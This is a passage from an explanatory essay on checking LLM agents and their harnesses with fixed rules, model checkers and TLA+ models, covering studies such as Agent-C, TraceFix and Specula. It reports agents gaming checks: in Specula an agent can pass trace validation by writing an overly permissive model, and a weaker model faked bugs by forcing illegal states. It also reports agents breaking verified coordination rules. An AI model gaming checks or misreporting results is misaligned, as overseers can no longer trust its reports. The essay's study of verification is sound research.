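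These results are weaker than they look. Sah and colleagues elsewhere describe the 94% as the share of conversations in which the verifier intercepted something, which is a different measure. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. After three attempts, the harness accepted the agent's last one even if the verifier had rejected it. A fixed rule would have kept blocking such attempts, and it could have compared each identifier with what the customer had typed.

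Fixed rules can increase the number of tasks completed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short Python checks did so in one case by blocking changes that would have corrupted a database beyond repair. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Each of these findings comes from a single study in a narrow setting, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

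### Faults in the harness

The Remote Agent's 1999 deadlock was in the ordinary code that carried out its plans, and harnesses have similar faults. OpenHands makes coding agents that each work in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a server. *It Told Me No*, by Vong and Widder, describes a race condition in the service that starts these sandboxes, which sometimes started two for the same conversation. The engineers drafted several fixes and modelled the service in Quint, a specification language related to TLA+. The Quint model showed that one fix was incomplete, and the engineers also saw the remaining bug in production.

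OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, limits how many requests for access can be pending at once. If the program checks the limit and then records the request in a separate step, two requests can arrive together, both pass the check and exceed the limit. The Remote Agent's daemon had the same kind of gap between a test and the action that followed it. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models of this and other risky parts of the program, such as the rules for approving commands. Many of the models have a deliberately broken version, used to confirm that the checker would find the fault. OpenClaw warns that the models can stop matching the real code. The repository that held them is no longer public, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks.

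Engineers can list the possible outcomes of a language-model call, such as "approve", "ask for changes" or "no answer", and have a model checker try all of them at every step, so the checker doesn't need to predict what the language model will do. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for groups of agents that share files and exchange messages. A language model writes the coordination rules in a language that translates into TLA+. A model checker searches for deadlocks, and the language model uses the counterexamples to repair the rules.

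In one of Xia and colleagues' tasks, seven agents write a long survey paper. The checker found that a central agent could finish while another was still revising its part and needed a reply. The second agent would then wait forever, as would three others that depended on it. Two repairs removed the deadlock, and the checker searched 7.7 million states without finding another violation. All 48 tasks eventually passed, each with at most four repairs.

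Real agents given the verified rules in their instructions still ran into deadlocks or endless loops in 14.1% of runs, compared with 31.1% under unverified rules. The harness rejected messages on channels that did not exist, but it did not force the agents to take the steps in the verified order. The proof applied only to agents that follow the rules, and these agents sometimes broke them. Xia and colleagues suggest having the harness track each agent's place in the sequence. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) instead generates each agent's program from one overall workflow in a way that rules out deadlocks, even if a language model wrote the workflow during the run. It does not yet handle language-model calls that never return.

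*Agentproof* (2026) automatically extracts the model from workflows built with common agent frameworks, so engineers no longer always have to write it by hand. Dantas and colleagues report that 27% of the 18 workflows it checked had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. Extraction works only if the workflow exists before the run. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), one survey found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects still used a variant of an unstructured loop, which leaves a tool like Agentproof little to extract.

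Other faults appear only when the harness and the model interact. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studies bugs in which a particular model response makes the harness misbehave, although neither looks faulty alone. A model checker can find such a bug if the engineers listed that kind of response among the possible outcomes. If they listed only "success" and "timeout", the checker will not try a reply that is cut off halfway through a command.

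### From six weeks to four hours

AI can now do in hours the kind of modelling that took the Ames group six weeks in 1997. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write and check TLA+ models of 48 open-source systems, including databases and libraries for running many tasks at once. The median system took 3.7 hours and cost $57.

Specula's agents read the code, its comments and old bug reports. From these they write invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state, and a model of the code that keeps only the behaviour relevant to those invariants. Next they modify the real program to record its steps, and test whether the model can reproduce the recording. An agent can cheat on this test by making the model too permissive. For example, a model that lets a computer vote for any candidate in an election can reproduce every recorded election, including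 ones that followed stricter rules. Specula therefore also searches the model for states that violate the invariants, which exposes many such shortcuts. Finally, the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real program.

The Ames group had no comparable way to test its model against the running executive. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Its developers had reported 89 by the time of the paper, and the maintainers of the affected systems had confirmed 68. The results depend on the procedure as well as the language model. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same model without special tools found two. A weaker model using Specula found ten, and it sometimes produced a fake bug by forcing the program into an illegal state.

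One of the bugs closely resembles the Remote Agent's deadlock. It was in a library that comes with the GCC compiler and lets a program run many threads, or parallel tasks. Threads that have finished their share of the work sleep at a barrier until the others finish. If events happen in one rare order, the library wakes a thread without marking that there is work to do. The thread goes back to sleep, and the program waits forever. The bug had been there for about five years. Finding it and one other bug took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

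AI also writes proofs that a computer can check. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro verified 86% of the programs in a standard test. The test supplies each program with a statement of what it should do, so the AI only has to find the proof. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on that kind of statement. It identifies five kinds of concurrency error in groups of language-model agents, but its proofs for three designs of the software that runs the agents rule out only one kind, and the proof for one design needs an extra assumption.

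### Choosing what to prove

Building a model or finding a proof therefore takes much less work than it used to. Choosing the requirement has also become easier, but the results are less reliable. Specula's agents had to revise their invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. For a network switch, they first required that the two gateways of a link never be on standby at the same time. The model checker found a legitimate situation in which both were, and the agents needed four corrections to get the requirement right.

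The agents could make such corrections because programmers had left evidence of what they intended. Databases are normally required to treat an entry as saved only once it is on disk. The agents learned from MongoDB's revision history that its developers had deliberately chosen a weaker guarantee to save time, and changed the requirement to match. But 87% of the invariants relied at least partly on the code and its comments, while only 20% relied on documentation or published literature. If a programmer misunderstood the task, an invariant taken from the code may repeat the misunderstanding, and the faulty code will then pass the check.

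*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) similarly uses a language model to propose specifications for code and a model checker to test them on all inputs up to a certain size. The checker can reject a specification that the code violates, but it cannot detect that one is missing. Cheng and colleagues admit that their invariants may not include every property a system should have.

Less than 1% of Specula's invariants require that something eventually happen. Three of the five errors that SPIN found in 1997 violated a requirement of that form. Specula looks for deadlocks separately, but that search would not find a task that waits forever while the rest of the program keeps running.

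Concurrent programs are also an easy case, because nearly everyone agrees that they should not lose data or stop working. An agent that handles somebody's money or email has few requirements that are so widely agreed on, and no revision history records what its user would consider harmful. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, human-labelled examples of hazardous tasks and asked it to write AgentSpec rules for household robots. The rules caught 71% of the hazards.
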